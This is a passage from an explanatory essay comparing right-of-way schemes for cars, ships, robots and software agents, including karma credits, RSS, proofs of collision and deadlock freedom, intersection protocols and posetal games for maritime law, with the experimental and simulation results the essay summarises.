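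The auction gets the full 2.5, but how much of that the agents keep depends on who receives the payment. The winner pays 1 in three-quarters of encounters and 3 in the rest, or 1.5 on average. If an outside company keeps this, the two agents are left with 1 between them, half of what a coin toss would have given them. If the agent that yields receives it, that agent can bid just under 3 whenever it expects a high bid, and collect almost 3 for waiting. Dividing the money among a large population mostly avoids this problem, since each bidder gets back only a tiny part of any payment it has pushed up.

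The main objection to bidding with money is that bids reflect wealth as well as need. A rich person who is slightly late can outbid a poor person on the way to hospital. The same problem arises with credits that people can trade for cash. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) notes that people who yield under such a scheme can sell their credits, but the wealthy still have a systematic advantage in getting the road. *CARMA* (2022) raises a similar concern about schemes that give commuters toll vouchers, because people on different incomes still don't get equal access to the fast lane. Among software agents, the one with the richest owner would have the advantage.

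### Karma credits

Karma schemes replace money with credits that agents can't buy or sell. An agent spends credits to go first and gains them when it yields, or when the scheme shares out what others have spent. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (2019) applies the idea to road crossings, with a fixed total of karma in the network and a limit on how much any vehicle can hold. An earlier karma scheme discouraged freeloading on file-sharing networks.

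Credits make agents hold back because credits spent now can't be used later. An agent that spends its credits to go first when its need is 1 may have none left when its need is 3. The crossing only requires a record of balances and bids that every agent accepts, so no one has to observe another agent's need. The winning bid gives the agents a visible difference that settles who yields.

Elokda and colleagues tested this with 400 people, recruited online, in groups of 20. Each person started with 9 credits and played 50 rounds, each against a random, anonymous opponent. In each round, they learned their own urgency and then bid. The higher bidder scored points equal to their urgency and paid their own bid, which the system shared equally among the group. In half of the groups, urgency was equally likely to be 1 or 5. In the others, it was usually 1, but 9 a quarter of the time. Some people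 could bid any amount they had, and others could bid only half of their credits or nothing.

Nineteen of the 20 groups scored higher than the expected score under random allocation. The median gain was about 5% in groups with frequent, moderate urgency and 9% in those with rare, high urgency. Always serving the more urgent person would have gained about 33% and 50% respectively, so people captured less than a fifth of the possible gain. Their most common mistake was bidding too much when their urgency was low. Those whose bids were within about one credit of the theoretical optimum got nearly all of the gain that theory predicts. Letting people choose only between bidding half and bidding nothing worked about as well as free bidding.

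These results may understate what software can achieve, because a program can calculate the optimal bid and stick to it. But the theory assumes that all agents draw their needs from the same distribution and give weight to the distant future. A program that exists for one task has no future needs to save for, so it would spend everything at once.

The main finding on fairness is that 90% of participants did better under karma than under random allocation. This compares each tenth of the participants, ranked by result, with the same tenth under random allocation, so it doesn't mean that 90% beat their own expected score. In the second-lowest tenth, the median person was about 13% below that score, compared with about 20% below under random allocation. The lowest tenth did worse under karma, with a median of 52% below the expected score against an average of 34% below under random allocation.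 Most of the people in it had stopped taking part, so the system bid zero for them.

Some evidence suggests that karma can work in practice. Elokda and colleagues describe how American food banks bid "shares" for donated food, and the system returns the spent shares to them at the end of each day. Participation and the flow of donations improved. But food banks are known organisations that deal with each other every day, unlike most pairs of programs or two cars that may never meet again.

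A simpler alternative is to give each agent a fixed number of urgent claims. If an agent expects to be in a hurry in half of 40 encounters, it gets 20. Elokda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people using such a quota came close to the best possible result. The designer has to know how often agents are in a hurry, but a rough estimate may be enough. In simulations where the quota was about half or double the right size, agents still achieved roughly half of the possible gain. That is more than the human karma bidders managed, although the simulated agents claimed urgency as honestly as the quota allowed.

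Karma addresses the objection about wealth, but not every objection about fairness. The credits an agent spends on an encounter show how urgent it is compared with the agent's other encounters, not with the other agent's need. An ambulance that is always in a hurry would run out of credits and then have to wait for vehicles on less urgent trips. It would need extra credits or a separate right to priority, and someone would have to decide who qualifies. An ordinary agent may also face an emergency just after spending its balance.

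The scheme can also reward agents for creating conflicts, depending on who receives the karma. *CARMA* describes a version that transfers karma directly from the agent that goes first to the one that yields. An agent could then go to crossings it didn't need to use, yield, and collect karma. Sharing the transferred karma equally among all agents, as in the experiment, removes this incentive.

Equal sharing creates another weakness when identities are easy to create. In the experiment, the accounts of people who had dropped out kept receiving their share until they reached the limit of 18 credits. An operator that could open accounts freely could leave a hundred of them idle until they filled, then use a full one at each encounter. Registration plates make this difficult with cars, but a program can copy itself in seconds, so a karma scheme for software would have to tie accounts to something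 harder to duplicate, such as a verified owner.

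## How can a rule be shown to prevent both collisions and deadlock?

The right-hand rule hardly needs a proof for two cars at a single crossing, because exactly one car waits if both read the situation correctly. A proof is harder for a road network, where cars have momentum, follow one another, change lanes and meet other cars at the next junction. A rule that gives a sensible result in each encounter could still leave a car unable to stop in time or a street deadlocked.

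### Why safety and liveness need separate proofs

As section 1 noted, cars that always wait are safe but never get anywhere. A rule therefore needs one proof that cars don't collide and another proof of liveness, which means that cars eventually get across.

Safety and liveness also need different kinds of proof. If a rule is unsafe, two cars collide at a particular moment. A designer can therefore prove safety one step at a time, by showing that each step is safe and leaves the cars in a position from which the next step can be safe too. Liveness doesn't fail at a particular moment, because a car that has waited for an hour might still go in the next minute. To prove that the car will eventually go, the designer has to find something that brings its turn closer, such as a queue that gets shorter or a priority that rises with waiting.

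Making cars wait more often tends to improve safety but put liveness at risk. For example, a designer who changes a rule to follow Section 2's advice to yield when in doubt has to check the liveness proof again.

### A protocol for a whole road network

In *Rules of the Road*, Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020) designed a protocol for driverless cars and proved that it prevents both collisions and deadlock. They model the road as a grid of points and time as a series of steps. Every car takes a turn in each step, in an order that depends on where the cars are. They call this a quasi-simultaneous game. It differs from the crossing game, in which both agents choose at the same moment.

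A car has precedence over any car behind it that is travelling the same way, even in the next lane. Cars that are level have equal precedence, and cars on different roads have none over each other. Each car works this out from its own surroundings, yet the results can't contradict each other, because that would require a circle of cars, each ahead of the next, and a car would have to be ahead of itself.

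Before its turn, a car chooses its preferred action using an ordered behavioural profile, which is a ranked list of ten requirements. Avoiding collisions and obeying traffic law rank above making progress, so the car will stop at a red light even if running it would bring the car closer to its destination.

The protocol then settles conflicts over lane changes. Suppose one car wants to change lanes while another, level with it or behind it in the other lane, wants to drive forward. The first car sends a request, and the two compare token counts. A car's count rises by one for each step in which it makes no progress and returns to zero when it moves forward. The car with more tokens wins, and ID numbers break ties. If the first car wins, it may change lanes only if the car behind it would still have room to stop.

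The safety proof depends on each car having a backup plan, which is to brake as hard as possible until it stops. In Cai and colleagues' simulations, a car can change its speed by at most one point per step. Suppose a car moving at two points per step is three points behind a stopped car. If it keeps its speed for one more step, it hits nothing but ends up right behind the stopped car. Even under full braking, it will then move one more point in the next step and hit the stopped car. The protocol therefore forbids the car to keep its speed. If it brakes immediately, it stops in time.

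Cai and colleagues assume every car starts with a safe backup plan. Such a car always has at least one permitted action, because it can carry out the plan. No permitted action causes a collision or ruins any car's backup plan, including that of the car taking the action. So every car still has a safe plan at the start of the next step, and the same argument applies to every later step.

The liveness proof starts with the roads on which cars reach their destinations. The car nearest its destination can get there, which clears the way for the car behind it, and so on back along the road. The proof then moves to the roads that feed into these, where the car nearest the junction eventually gets through on a green light. A car waiting to change lanes also eventually gets to do so, because its token count keeps rising while the counts of the cars that get past it reset to zero.

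This backward reasoning fails if the roads form a loop, because every car in the loop might be waiting for the one ahead. The theorem rules this out by requiring sparse traffic. If the smallest loop has M points outside its junctions, the whole network must hold fewer than M − 1 cars. For a loop of 40 points, that means at most 38 cars, however large the network is. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is conservative. They simulated traffic above the limit on three maps, with 100 runs of 250 steps on each, and saw no collisions or deadlocks. By the end of the runs, 77% of cars had reached their destinations on a straight road, but only 36% and 43% had done so on two city grids. Even where the theorem applies, it sets no deadline, because liveness requires only that each car eventually arrive.

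The proofs assume that all cars follow the protocol, have the same physical abilities, and report their token counts and next intended actions without error. Requiring cars to report their intended actions avoids the problem of hidden intentions rather than solving it. A car that inflated its token count could win every lane change, much as a program can gain by calling every request urgent. The proofs also don't cover the unmarked crossing from section 1, because they assume that every junction has traffic lights.

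A later version, *Rules of the Road* (2023), describes the protocol as a behavioural contract that can also be used to assign blame. The theorem rules out collisions under its assumptions, so if cars do collide, at least one assumption must have failed, and an investigator can check each of them.

The safety argument could also apply to programs, but only to those that can abandon a task at any moment without damaging another program's work, because abandoning the task is their backup plan.

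### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and its safe distance

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed a different set of rules in 2017, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They intended it to prevent all accidents if every car follows it. One rule is not to hit another car from behind, and RSS turns this into a minimum distance by considering the worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind speeds up throughout its response time and only then brakes, no harder than RSS requires of it. The gap must be at least

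d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2B

where v is the speed of the car behind, t its response time, a its greatest acceleration and b the braking it must at least apply. The speed of the car in front is u, and its hardest possible braking is B. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The car behind takes one second to respond, can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during that second, and then brakes at 4. The car in front can brake at 8. The car behind covers 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second before it starts braking, then needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 21 + 60.5 − 25, or 56.5 metres. If the car behind were also sure to brake at 8, about 26 metres would be enough, so more than half of the gap allows for a difference in braking.

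For this calculation, the car behind only has to assume that the car in front will never slow down faster than B, so it doesn't need to guess what the other driver intends. That assumption fails if the car in front hits a stationary lorry, and a designer could also guess B wrongly for an unfamiliar vehicle.

### How "given, not taken" permits a standstill

Another RSS principle is that right of way "is given, not taken". A car may not push through a crossing merely because it has legal priority. It has to wait until the others let it go. This protects a car with priority from one that fails to yield, but it can lead to deadlock.

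Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found the problem by translating some of the RSS rules into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission (*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, 2020). Engineers usually reason about driverless cars with logics of what must or might happen. Necessity in those logics can't represent duty, because whatever is necessary is also true, and a car can break a duty. In the version of deontic logic that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use, an agent ought to bring something about if all of its best available actions guarantee it.

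Put simply, the principle forbids a car to proceed unless the others have granted it the right of way. If no car grants it to any other, they must all stay where they are, and none has broken the rule. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore suggest adding "and some car is given the right-of-way".

They had to decide who would have this extra duty. Under their first attempt at formalising the principle, a car that slid on a wet road and couldn't avoid entering the crossing would have had a duty to make every other car give way, which it has no power to do. They therefore gave the whole group the duty to grant the right of way to one of its members.

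The amendment makes a standstill a violation, but it doesn't tell any particular car what to do. If two cars arrive together and each yields to the other, both keep waiting. The group needs something like the right-hand rule to turn its shared duty into a separate instruction for each car. The amendment is also weaker than liveness, because the group could satisfy it by granting the right of way to the same car every time.

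RSS partly remedies overcaution in lane changes with a rule that a car shouldn't wait for a gap so large that nobody else has to adjust. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write this as a duty not to insist on being granted the right of way, and note that it sometimes requires a car to force its way in. That is hard to reconcile with the principle that right of way is given. A designer would have to specify when each duty applies and how another car can tell.

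What counts as giving right of way is also unclear. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mention slowing down as an example, but a car may also slow for a bump in the road. If designers want every car to recognise when right of way has been given, they have to define giving it by a visible act, as in section 3's behavioural rule.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found another gap in RSS, which makes a car responsible only for accidents between itself and others. If a car brakes repeatedly for no reason, and the car behind it has to brake too and gets hit by a third, RSS doesn't hold the first car responsible. In the logic they use, a car that could have refrained from helping to cause an accident but chose not to has helped to cause it. They conclude that RSS in effect allows cars to help cause accidents between others.

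In *Safe and Interpretable Autonomous Systems Design*, Cai (2021) makes the more general criticism that RSS doesn't guarantee that cars will make progress. RSS's safety claim also depends on every car following the rules. The deontic analysis simplifies further by assuming that all the cars share a common goal, which may not be true of programs from competing firms.

### Can a rule depend only on relative position?

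A designer can have a computer search for a rule instead of inventing one and then proving that it works. Zhu and Lin (2024) did this with answer set programming in *On Computing Universal Plans for Partially Observable Multi-Agent Path Finding*. The programmer specifies the conditions that a solution must meet, and a solver either finds a solution or proves that none exists.

In the main tests, two agents moved around an empty map of 6 × 6 squares. In each step, an agent could move up, down, left or right, or stay put. It knew the map and its own position and goal, but not the other agent's goal. It could see the other agent only within a certain range, and the agents couldn't send messages. An agent that reached its goal stopped there and became an obstacle. A plan was acceptable only if, from every possible pair of starting squares, it brought both agents to their goals without a collision.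 There are 36 × 35, or 1,260, ways to place the two goals, and the solver treated each as a separate problem.

Zhu and Lin first required each agent to head straight for its goal whenever it saw no other agent. Under this requirement, a plan existed for only 8 of the 1,260 goal pairs when agents could see one square away, but for every pair when they could see two. At the shorter range, two agents with an empty square between them can't see each other, so both may step into it.

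Increasing the agents' range of sight from two squares to three did not help when they always had to take the most direct step towards their goals, even after meeting. The solver found plans for only 244 pairs at either range. Agents sometimes have to move away from their goals to get past each other.

Zhu and Lin then looked for something closer to a traffic rule, which both agents would follow whenever they saw each other. The solver found one for all 1,260 goal pairs when the rule could depend on an agent's location as well as the other agent's relative position. It found none when the rule could depend only on relative position, even if the agents could see the whole map.

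Zhu and Lin suggest that this is because the map has edges, and agents near an edge have to behave differently from those in the middle. Their relative-only rule assigns one move to each relative position, and that move must be possible wherever the position occurs. For example, if the other agent is in the next square to the right, the rule can't assign "up", "down" or "left", because those moves are impossible in the top row, the bottom row and the leftmost column respectively. The agent can then only stay put or step right, into the other agent. Similarly, the other agent can only stay put or step left. So if neither has reached its goal, they either collide or stay there forever, however far they can see.

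This doesn't show that right-of-way rules based on relative position fail. Under the right-hand rule, one car waits and the other is free to follow its own route, whereas Zhu and Lin's relative-only rule dictates both agents' moves and ignores their goals. Their definition of relative position also omits the other agent's heading, which is a large part of approach behaviour. But a right-of-way rule designed for open space can probably also fail at the edges. For example, a ship can't turn to starboard if there are rocks on that side.

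The positive result doesn't show that any single rule works for every pair of goals, because the solver knew both goals and could choose a different rule for each pair. Each plan also depends on the other agent following its half of the same solution. The method is hard to extend to larger groups. With a range of two squares, the solver took 7.5 seconds to find a plan for two agents on a 6 × 6 map and more than four hours for three.

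### Claiming a time slot by radio

If agents can send messages, they can settle who goes first before they reach the point of conflict. *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes a protocol for quiet junctions where a central controller would cost too much. Cars broadcast only two kinds of message, Claim and Cancel. A Claim gives the car's lane, its turn, and the times it will enter and leave the junction. The car sends a Cancel if it gives up that slot.

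Suppose car A claims the junction from 10 to 12 seconds and car B claims it from 11 to 13 seconds, on a path that crosses A's. Between moving cars, the one that will leave first has priority, so B must claim a slot that starts after A leaves. A car that has stopped at the junction has priority over one that is still moving. If both have stopped, the car on the right has priority. If that doesn't decide it, priority goes to a car that isn't turning, and then to the car with the lower ID number. A car must broadcast its claim for at least 0.4 seconds before it enters, and may not enter if another car's claim has priority over its own.

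This removes the near-tie problem from section 2 because both cars compare the same broadcast numbers instead of relying on their own measurements. Even if A's estimate of its exit time is slightly off, A and B agree on whose claim wins, as long as they have received each other's latest messages.

In simulations of a four-way junction, cars using the protocol had almost no delay when fewer than one arrived every five seconds, compared with delays of about 3 seconds at a four-way stop and about 18 seconds at a traffic light. Queues built up when arrivals exceeded about two cars every five seconds.

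VanMiddlesworth and colleagues tested the protocol in 400 half-hour simulations at each rate of message loss, but didn't prove that it is safe. The system behaved normally when it lost fewer than 40% of messages. Collisions occurred in 5 of 1,200 runs at losses of 40% to 60%, and in 7 of 200 runs at 70%. Even if none of the 1,600 runs at the four lowest loss rates had a collision, the true collision rate at those settings could still be as high as about one in 530 runs, at 95% confidence. A proof would rule out collisions altogether, provided that its assumptions held.

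Lost messages are dangerous here because if B never receives A's claim, it treats the road as empty and doesn't wait. In an earlier system by two of the same researchers, Dresner and Stone, cars had to get permission from a controller before they entered, so a lost message could delay a car but couldn't cause a collision. Similarly, a lost message is a risk for a program that takes a file because nobody has objected, but not for one that waits for a lock.

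The protocol also relies on cars sending accurate information. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues think cars have little reason to misreport their lane or exit time, because a false claim could cause a crash. But a moving car could gain priority by claiming that it had stopped. Digital signatures prevent a car from using another's identity, but not from making this false claim. The researchers suggest random checks with penalties.

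### Safety when messages get lost

*A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden, 2024) proves that a protocol can prevent both collisions and deadlock even when some cars can't send messages. The model covers any layout of lanes and any number of cars. A car "knows" something if it is true in every situation that fits what the car has observed. A car may go only if it knows that its path doesn't conflict with that of any car that has priority over it and is about to go.

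In a simple version, priority passes from lane to lane according to a shared clock. Suppose four lanes, numbered 0 to 3, lead into a junction. At step 6, lane 2 has the highest priority, followed by lanes 3, 0 and 1. At step 7, lane 3 has the highest priority. The car at the front of each lane broadcasts its planned direction.

Suppose the front car in lane 3 wants to go straight at step 6. If the car in lane 2 announces a turn that won't cross its path, both can go at once. If the car in lane 3 hears nothing from lane 2, that lane may be empty, or it may hold a car with a broken transmitter. The car in lane 3 must therefore allow for every move that a car in lane 2 could safely make, and it waits if any of them would cross its path. At step 7, it has top priority and can go regardless of what it has heard, because the other cars must allow for it in the same way.

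The same example shows why the protocol is live. Each lane gets top priority once every four steps, so a car at the front waits at most three steps. A car with five others ahead of it gets through within 24 steps.

In this model, the clock alone is enough for both safety and liveness. If no car can broadcast, the protocol works like a traffic light, because every car can tell from the time and the lane numbers whose turn it is. Alpturer and colleagues proved that this is optimal for cars with no other information, meaning that no other safe and live protocol does better under every pattern of arrivals where the two differ. A protocol does better under a given pattern if, at the first step where the two let different cars through, it lets through all the same cars plus at least one more. For example, starting the cycle with a different lane helps a car that arrives early in that lane but delays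 a car that arrives early in another. Messages reduce waiting by letting more cars go at once, because each car can rule out conflicts that it would otherwise have to allow for.

An older car without a radio can also use the junction, because the others treat it like a car whose transmitter has failed. It still has to know the time and follow the priority order.

The proof covers transmitter failures but not receiver failures. When a transmitter fails, none of the cars at the front of the lanes receives the message, so they all still have the same list of announced moves. If one car's receiver failed, its list would differ from the others'. Alpturer and colleagues believe their method also works in that case, but they haven't proved it. In VanMiddlesworth and colleagues' protocol, lost messages can leave cars with inconsistent information.

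Shared clocks are easier to arrange for programs than for cars at a remote junction, and the proof doesn't depend on how cars work. But it assumes that an agent can finish what it is doing within one step. A program that holds a file for an unpredictable time would break that assumption, as would a car that stalled in the junction.

The proof also assumes that every car follows the protocol and announces its true path. Alpturer and colleagues leave to future work the case where cars deviate from the protocol to cross earlier. If a car announced a right turn and then drove straight, a car that relied on the announcement could be in its way.

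## What happens when three or more agents meet?

Most right-of-way rules only determine which of two agents must yield, and they can fail when a third or fourth arrives, even if every agent obeys them. Alpturer and colleagues' protocol works for any number of cars because it uses a shared clock to put all the lanes in a single order.

Suppose four cars reach a crossing at the same moment, one from each direction, and all are going straight. Cars that face each other can pass in separate lanes, so only cars on perpendicular roads are in conflict. Under the right-hand rule, the car from the south waits for the car from the east, which waits for the car from the north, which waits for the car from the west, which waits for the car from the south. The rule decides who goes first in each conflicting pair, but the four cars together are deadlocked. Waiting longer doesn't help, because as long as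 no car moves, each must still yield to the one on its right.

A designer who tested the rule on every pair of cars would not find this fault. It also disappears if one road is empty. Without the car from the west, the car from the north has nobody on its right and goes first, followed by the car from the east and then the car from the south.

### Why pairwise rules form cycles

Every group has an oldest member, because if A is older than B and B is older than C, then A is older than C. But four cars around a crossing can each have another car on the right, so if each yields to the right, none can go first. Cai and colleagues' protocol avoids such circles by giving precedence to the car ahead.

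Cycles become more likely in larger groups if priority is decided independently for each pair. Suppose several agents want the same space and a separate fair coin toss decides priority between each pair. With n agents, the chance that one of them has priority over all the others is n/2ⁿ⁻¹. This is 75% for three agents, 50% for four and about 2% for ten. Otherwise, every agent has to wait for at least one other. Real rules aren't random, so these figures don't predict how often traffic would lock up. But an arbitrary choice is much safer if it ranks the whole group at once.

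Programs can form the same kind of circle. Suppose three programs each hold one file and need the file that the next program holds. If each program keeps its file until it has finished, all three wait forever. A standard remedy is to number the files and require every program to lock them in ascending order. A program that holds file 3 then never waits for file 1 or 2, so no circle can form.

### Putting the whole group in order

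The simplest remedy is a total order, which ranks every agent above or below every other, so any group has a top member that can go first. Identity numbers provide a fixed order, and Alpturer and colleagues' clock provides a rotating one.

A total order can also serve as a backup to a pairwise rule. For example, when four cars are all waiting, the one from the north could go first. The other three would wait under the right-hand rule anyway, so only the northern car has to recognise the deadlock. If it mistakenly detects a car on the empty southern road, it could pull out in front of the car from the west, which has nobody on its right.

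A random tie-break requires less agreement in advance, but it becomes less reliable as the group grows. Suppose each waiting car picks a random delay of up to 10 seconds, and the others need half a second to notice that a car has moved. With two cars, there is about a 10% chance that the second car to start does so before noticing the first. With four cars, that chance rises to about 19%. The cars would have to roll forward slowly enough to stop and try again. Delays of up to 50 seconds would cut the four-car chance to about 4%, but the cars would then wait an average of 10 seconds for the first one to move, instead of 2.

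A central coordinator can choose the order in which agents go, taking everyone's route into account. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robots in tight spaces, describes central planners that find collision-free paths for a whole group, including some that find paths that are optimal for the group as a whole. But the computation grows rapidly with the number of robots, and every robot has to communicate with the coordinator and obey it, which is easier to arrange in a warehouse with one owner than at sea.

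### When one ship has two conflicting duties

Even a group with a clear order can face conflicting duties. Suppose a ship has a faster vessel coming up behind it and another crossing from its starboard side. It must hold its course and speed for the overtaking vessel, but it must also turn to starboard for the crossing one. The crossing vessel has priority over both of the others, so the order contains no cycle. The duties conflict because a vessel with priority at sea, unlike a car with priority in the crossing game, must hold its course so that the yielding vessel can plan around it.

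Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* that the COLREGs put avoiding a collision above strict compliance, but don't specify which duty a crew should break when two conflict. An international code adopted in 2026 requires autonomous vessels to comply with the COLREGs, so their makers need to decide which duty a vessel should break.

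One answer is to rank the duties, as Verma, Varghese and colleagues propose in *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*. They base their ranking on court rulings and on the legal principle that a specific rule overrides a general one. Emergencies come first, then a vessel's status (such as fishing), poor visibility, special waters such as narrow channels, and finally the ordinary overtaking, head-on and crossing rules. The software records which rule overrode which, so that an investigator can trace its decisions.

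In one worked example, a cargo ship must yield to a tanker crossing from starboard and to a fishing vessel on its port side. The duty to the fishing vessel ranks higher, so the ship may not turn to port in front of it. A large turn to starboard could run the ship aground in shallow water, so it slows down substantially and turns only slightly. In another example, a ship is overtaking in a narrow channel when a third vessel approaches from starboard. The ship gives up overtaking and slows down, letting both other vessels go ahead.

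In both examples, the ship must yield to both of the others, so slowing down satisfies both duties. Neither example includes a duty to hold course and speed, which slowing down would break. Ranking also cannot resolve a conflict between duties of the same rank. If three similar ships approach one point from evenly spaced directions, the same crossing rule requires each to yield to the ship on its right and hold course for the one on its left. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that no legal text sets out their ranking, and they assume perfect sensors.

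### Games with partly ordered preferences

Lawmakers may have good reason to leave some duties unranked, so Lercher and Mahesh's group use posetal games (from "partially ordered set"), in which each player's preferences are only partly ordered.

In one example, two robots meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Each robot's most important duty is to avoid a collision. It must also keep a certain distance from the other robot and stay inside a marked area, but neither of these duties outranks the other. Suppose one path causes a collision, a second stays inside the area but passes too close, and a third keeps its distance but leaves the area. The robot must reject the first path but may choose either of the others.

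In a posetal game, one option is at least as good as another if, for every concern on which it does worse, it does better on some more important concern. If collisions rank first, no amount of saved time can make up for one. By contrast, a planner that adds up weighted penalties, with −10 for a collision and −1 for each minute of delay, would accept a certain collision to save 11 minutes.

For ships, Lercher and colleagues rank collision avoidance above the duties to yield and to hold course, but don't rank those two against each other. A regulator would write this ranking once. When several ships meet, software works out which duties each ship owes to each of the others and scores every possible plan on them. A plan scores zero on a duty it fulfils, so doing more than the law requires doesn't raise the score. It gets a negative score on a duty it breaches, and larger breaches score lower.

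A ship's owner can add private aims, such as a short route, below all the legal concerns. These aims only decide between plans with identical legal scores. The owner can also rank two duties that the law leaves unranked, or combine them into one score, but can't reverse a ranking the law sets. Each of these permitted changes is called a refinement because it keeps every existing strict preference and may add new ones.

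Refinement can remove equilibria but can't create illegal ones. In this framework, a joint plan is legal if each ship breaks the law as little as it can, given what the others do. If a joint plan is illegal, at least one ship has an alternative that ranks strictly higher under the law. That ship's private aims can't override this ranking, so it would still gain by switching, and the plan can't be an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies when a regulator adds a new priority to the law.

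In a simulated encounter of three similar ships, 102 joint plans were equilibria under the law alone. Adding a preference for each ship to reach its goal quickly left 17. When one owner ranked yielding above holding course, 11 remained, and when another chose the opposite ranking, 6 remained. When the group included a fishing vessel, changing the law to prioritise duties towards such vessels reduced the legal equilibria from 92 to 50. In all 42 plans this removed, a powered ship failed to yield to the fishing vessel.

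However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that any equilibrium will remain. If one owner wants to stay close to another ship and that ship's owner wants to keep away, every joint plan might give one of them a reason to change course.

### How ships can agree on a plan

Several equilibria usually remain, so the ships still have to choose the same one, as in the crossing game. They could agree easily if they knew each other's private aims, but their owners may not want to reveal them. Lercher and Mahesh's group propose two protocols in which ships exchange only joint plans, each specifying a path for every ship.

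In the first, called belief play, each ship must know the law and all the paths the others could take, but it needn't know their private aims. It assumes that the others care only about the law, and works out which joint plans would be equilibria given that assumption and its own true aims. It then broadcasts all these plans. The ships keep only the plans that everyone has proposed, and choose the one with the best total compliance according to a public formula. A fixed public rule breaks ties.

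This works because each ship checks whether its own part of a plan suits it, which it knows better than the others do. A plan that every ship proposes suits all of them, so it is a true equilibrium. Every true equilibrium also appears on every ship's list, because assuming less about the other ships' aims can only add candidates. If time runs out before the ships find a common plan, they can fall back on any plan one of them has proposed. That plan will be legal, although some ship may have a private reason to depart from it.

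In belief play, ships don't state their private aims outright, but the plans a ship leaves off its list are evidence of what it wants. A ship can also veto a plan it dislikes by not proposing it, and the others can't tell whether it was honest because they don't know its aims. The guarantee depends on every ship listing its equilibria truthfully and then following the chosen plan.

The second protocol is distributed best response. Each ship needs to know only its own possible paths, its aims and its legal duties. The ships pass round a joint plan that starts with one path from each of them. Each ship in turn replaces its own path with the best response to the others' current paths. When the plan goes all the way round without a change, it is an equilibrium. A ship discloses only the paths it chooses. However, the plan may keep changing forever, and the first equilibrium the ships reach may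 be a poor one. They also have no legal plan to fall back on if they have to stop early.

### Seven simulated encounters at sea

Lercher and colleagues tested the framework on five layouts with two to four ships, plus two variants in which one ship was fishing. Each ship had a limited set of paths and committed to one before the encounter began. The table shows how many duties ships broke under the best equilibrium and, for the four encounters in which the researchers compared the protocols, how many messages each protocol needed.

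| Encounter | Ships | Duties broken | Messages, belief play | Messages, one best-response run (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| Crossing, one ship fishing | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| Triangle | 3 | 3 | 159 | 11.4 |
| Triangle, one ship fishing | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| Crossing and overtaking | 3 | 2 | 22 | 11.4 |
| Four ships of different kinds | 4 | 5 | 124 | 17.6 |
| Four-ship "gauntlet" | 4 | 2 | 271 | 16.8 |

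No ships collided. In the triangle, each ship had to yield to one of the others and hold course for the third. All three turned to starboard, which fulfilled their duties to yield but broke their duties to hold course. The same kind of cycle stops four cars at a crossing, but in open water the ships have room to turn. When one ship in the triangle was fishing, both others had to yield to it, which removed the cycle and left only one broken duty.

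Of the 13 broken duties, 10 were duties to hold course. The researchers classified all 13 as forced, meaning that the ship had no other path that would have improved its compliance with that duty without making things worse on a more important or unranked one. This had to be true of any equilibrium, because such a path would rank strictly higher under the law. The classification therefore confirms that the software worked as intended, and gives an investigator a reason for each breach. However, a path that the researchers left off the menu might have avoided the breach. Because the two kinds of duty are unranked, even a slight loss on a duty to yield can excuse a large breach of a duty to hold course.

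The framework can also identify rule-breakers without knowing anyone's private aims. An investigator takes the other ships' paths as given and checks whether the suspect had a path that ranks strictly higher under the law than the one it took. In four tests, one ship headed straight for its goal at full speed and ignored the law while the others responded legally. The check identified that ship as a rule-breaker in three tests. In the fourth, the ship had priority over both others, so the law required it to go straight ahead. Lercher and colleagues state in their abstract that they identified rule-breakers "in all tested cases", which is true only if the ship in the fourth test doesn't count as one. The check is based only on what a ship did, so it can't identify one that would have broken the law in other circumstances.

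A single run of best response took far fewer messages than belief play, but it often ended in a worse equilibrium. The ships could improve the result by starting again from different plans. In the crossing and overtaking encounter, they found the best equilibrium within ten starts but not within five. Ten starts would take about 114 messages, compared with 22 for belief play. In the gauntlet, the result was still slightly short of the best after 20 starts, or about 336 messages. The triangle was the only encounter where best response matched belief play with fewer messages, at about 57 for five starts.

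The researchers give no computation times, so the tests don't show whether ships could use either protocol during a real encounter. In most of the tests, the software checked every possible joint plan, up to 164,934 of them. In the triangle, each ship had 41 paths to choose from, which makes 68,921 combinations. Four such ships would have 2.8 million, and ten would have about 13 quadrillion. Lercher and Mahesh's group say real ships would need faster methods.

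Two vessels can already plan in real time. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) describes ten head-on and ten crossing encounters in which both vessels' planners ran ten times a second, with no collisions or rule violations. In the illustrated head-on encounter, each vessel planned half of the avoidance manoeuvre and predicted that the other would do the rest.

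### Robots that share the work of avoiding each other

Robots can avoid collisions without agreeing on a joint plan or knowing each other's goals. Under a widely used method called optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a robot needs to know only its neighbours' positions, sizes and velocities. The robot works out which of its own velocities would lead to a collision, assuming that each neighbour will do half the work of avoiding it.

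Suppose two robots will collide unless their relative velocity changes by 0.4 metres per second to one side. Each robot changes its own velocity by 0.2 metres per second, in opposite directions. When there are more robots, each neighbour rules out some of a robot's possible velocities, and the robot picks the remaining one closest to the velocity it wanted. Each extra neighbour adds only one restriction, so the calculation stays quick in a crowd.

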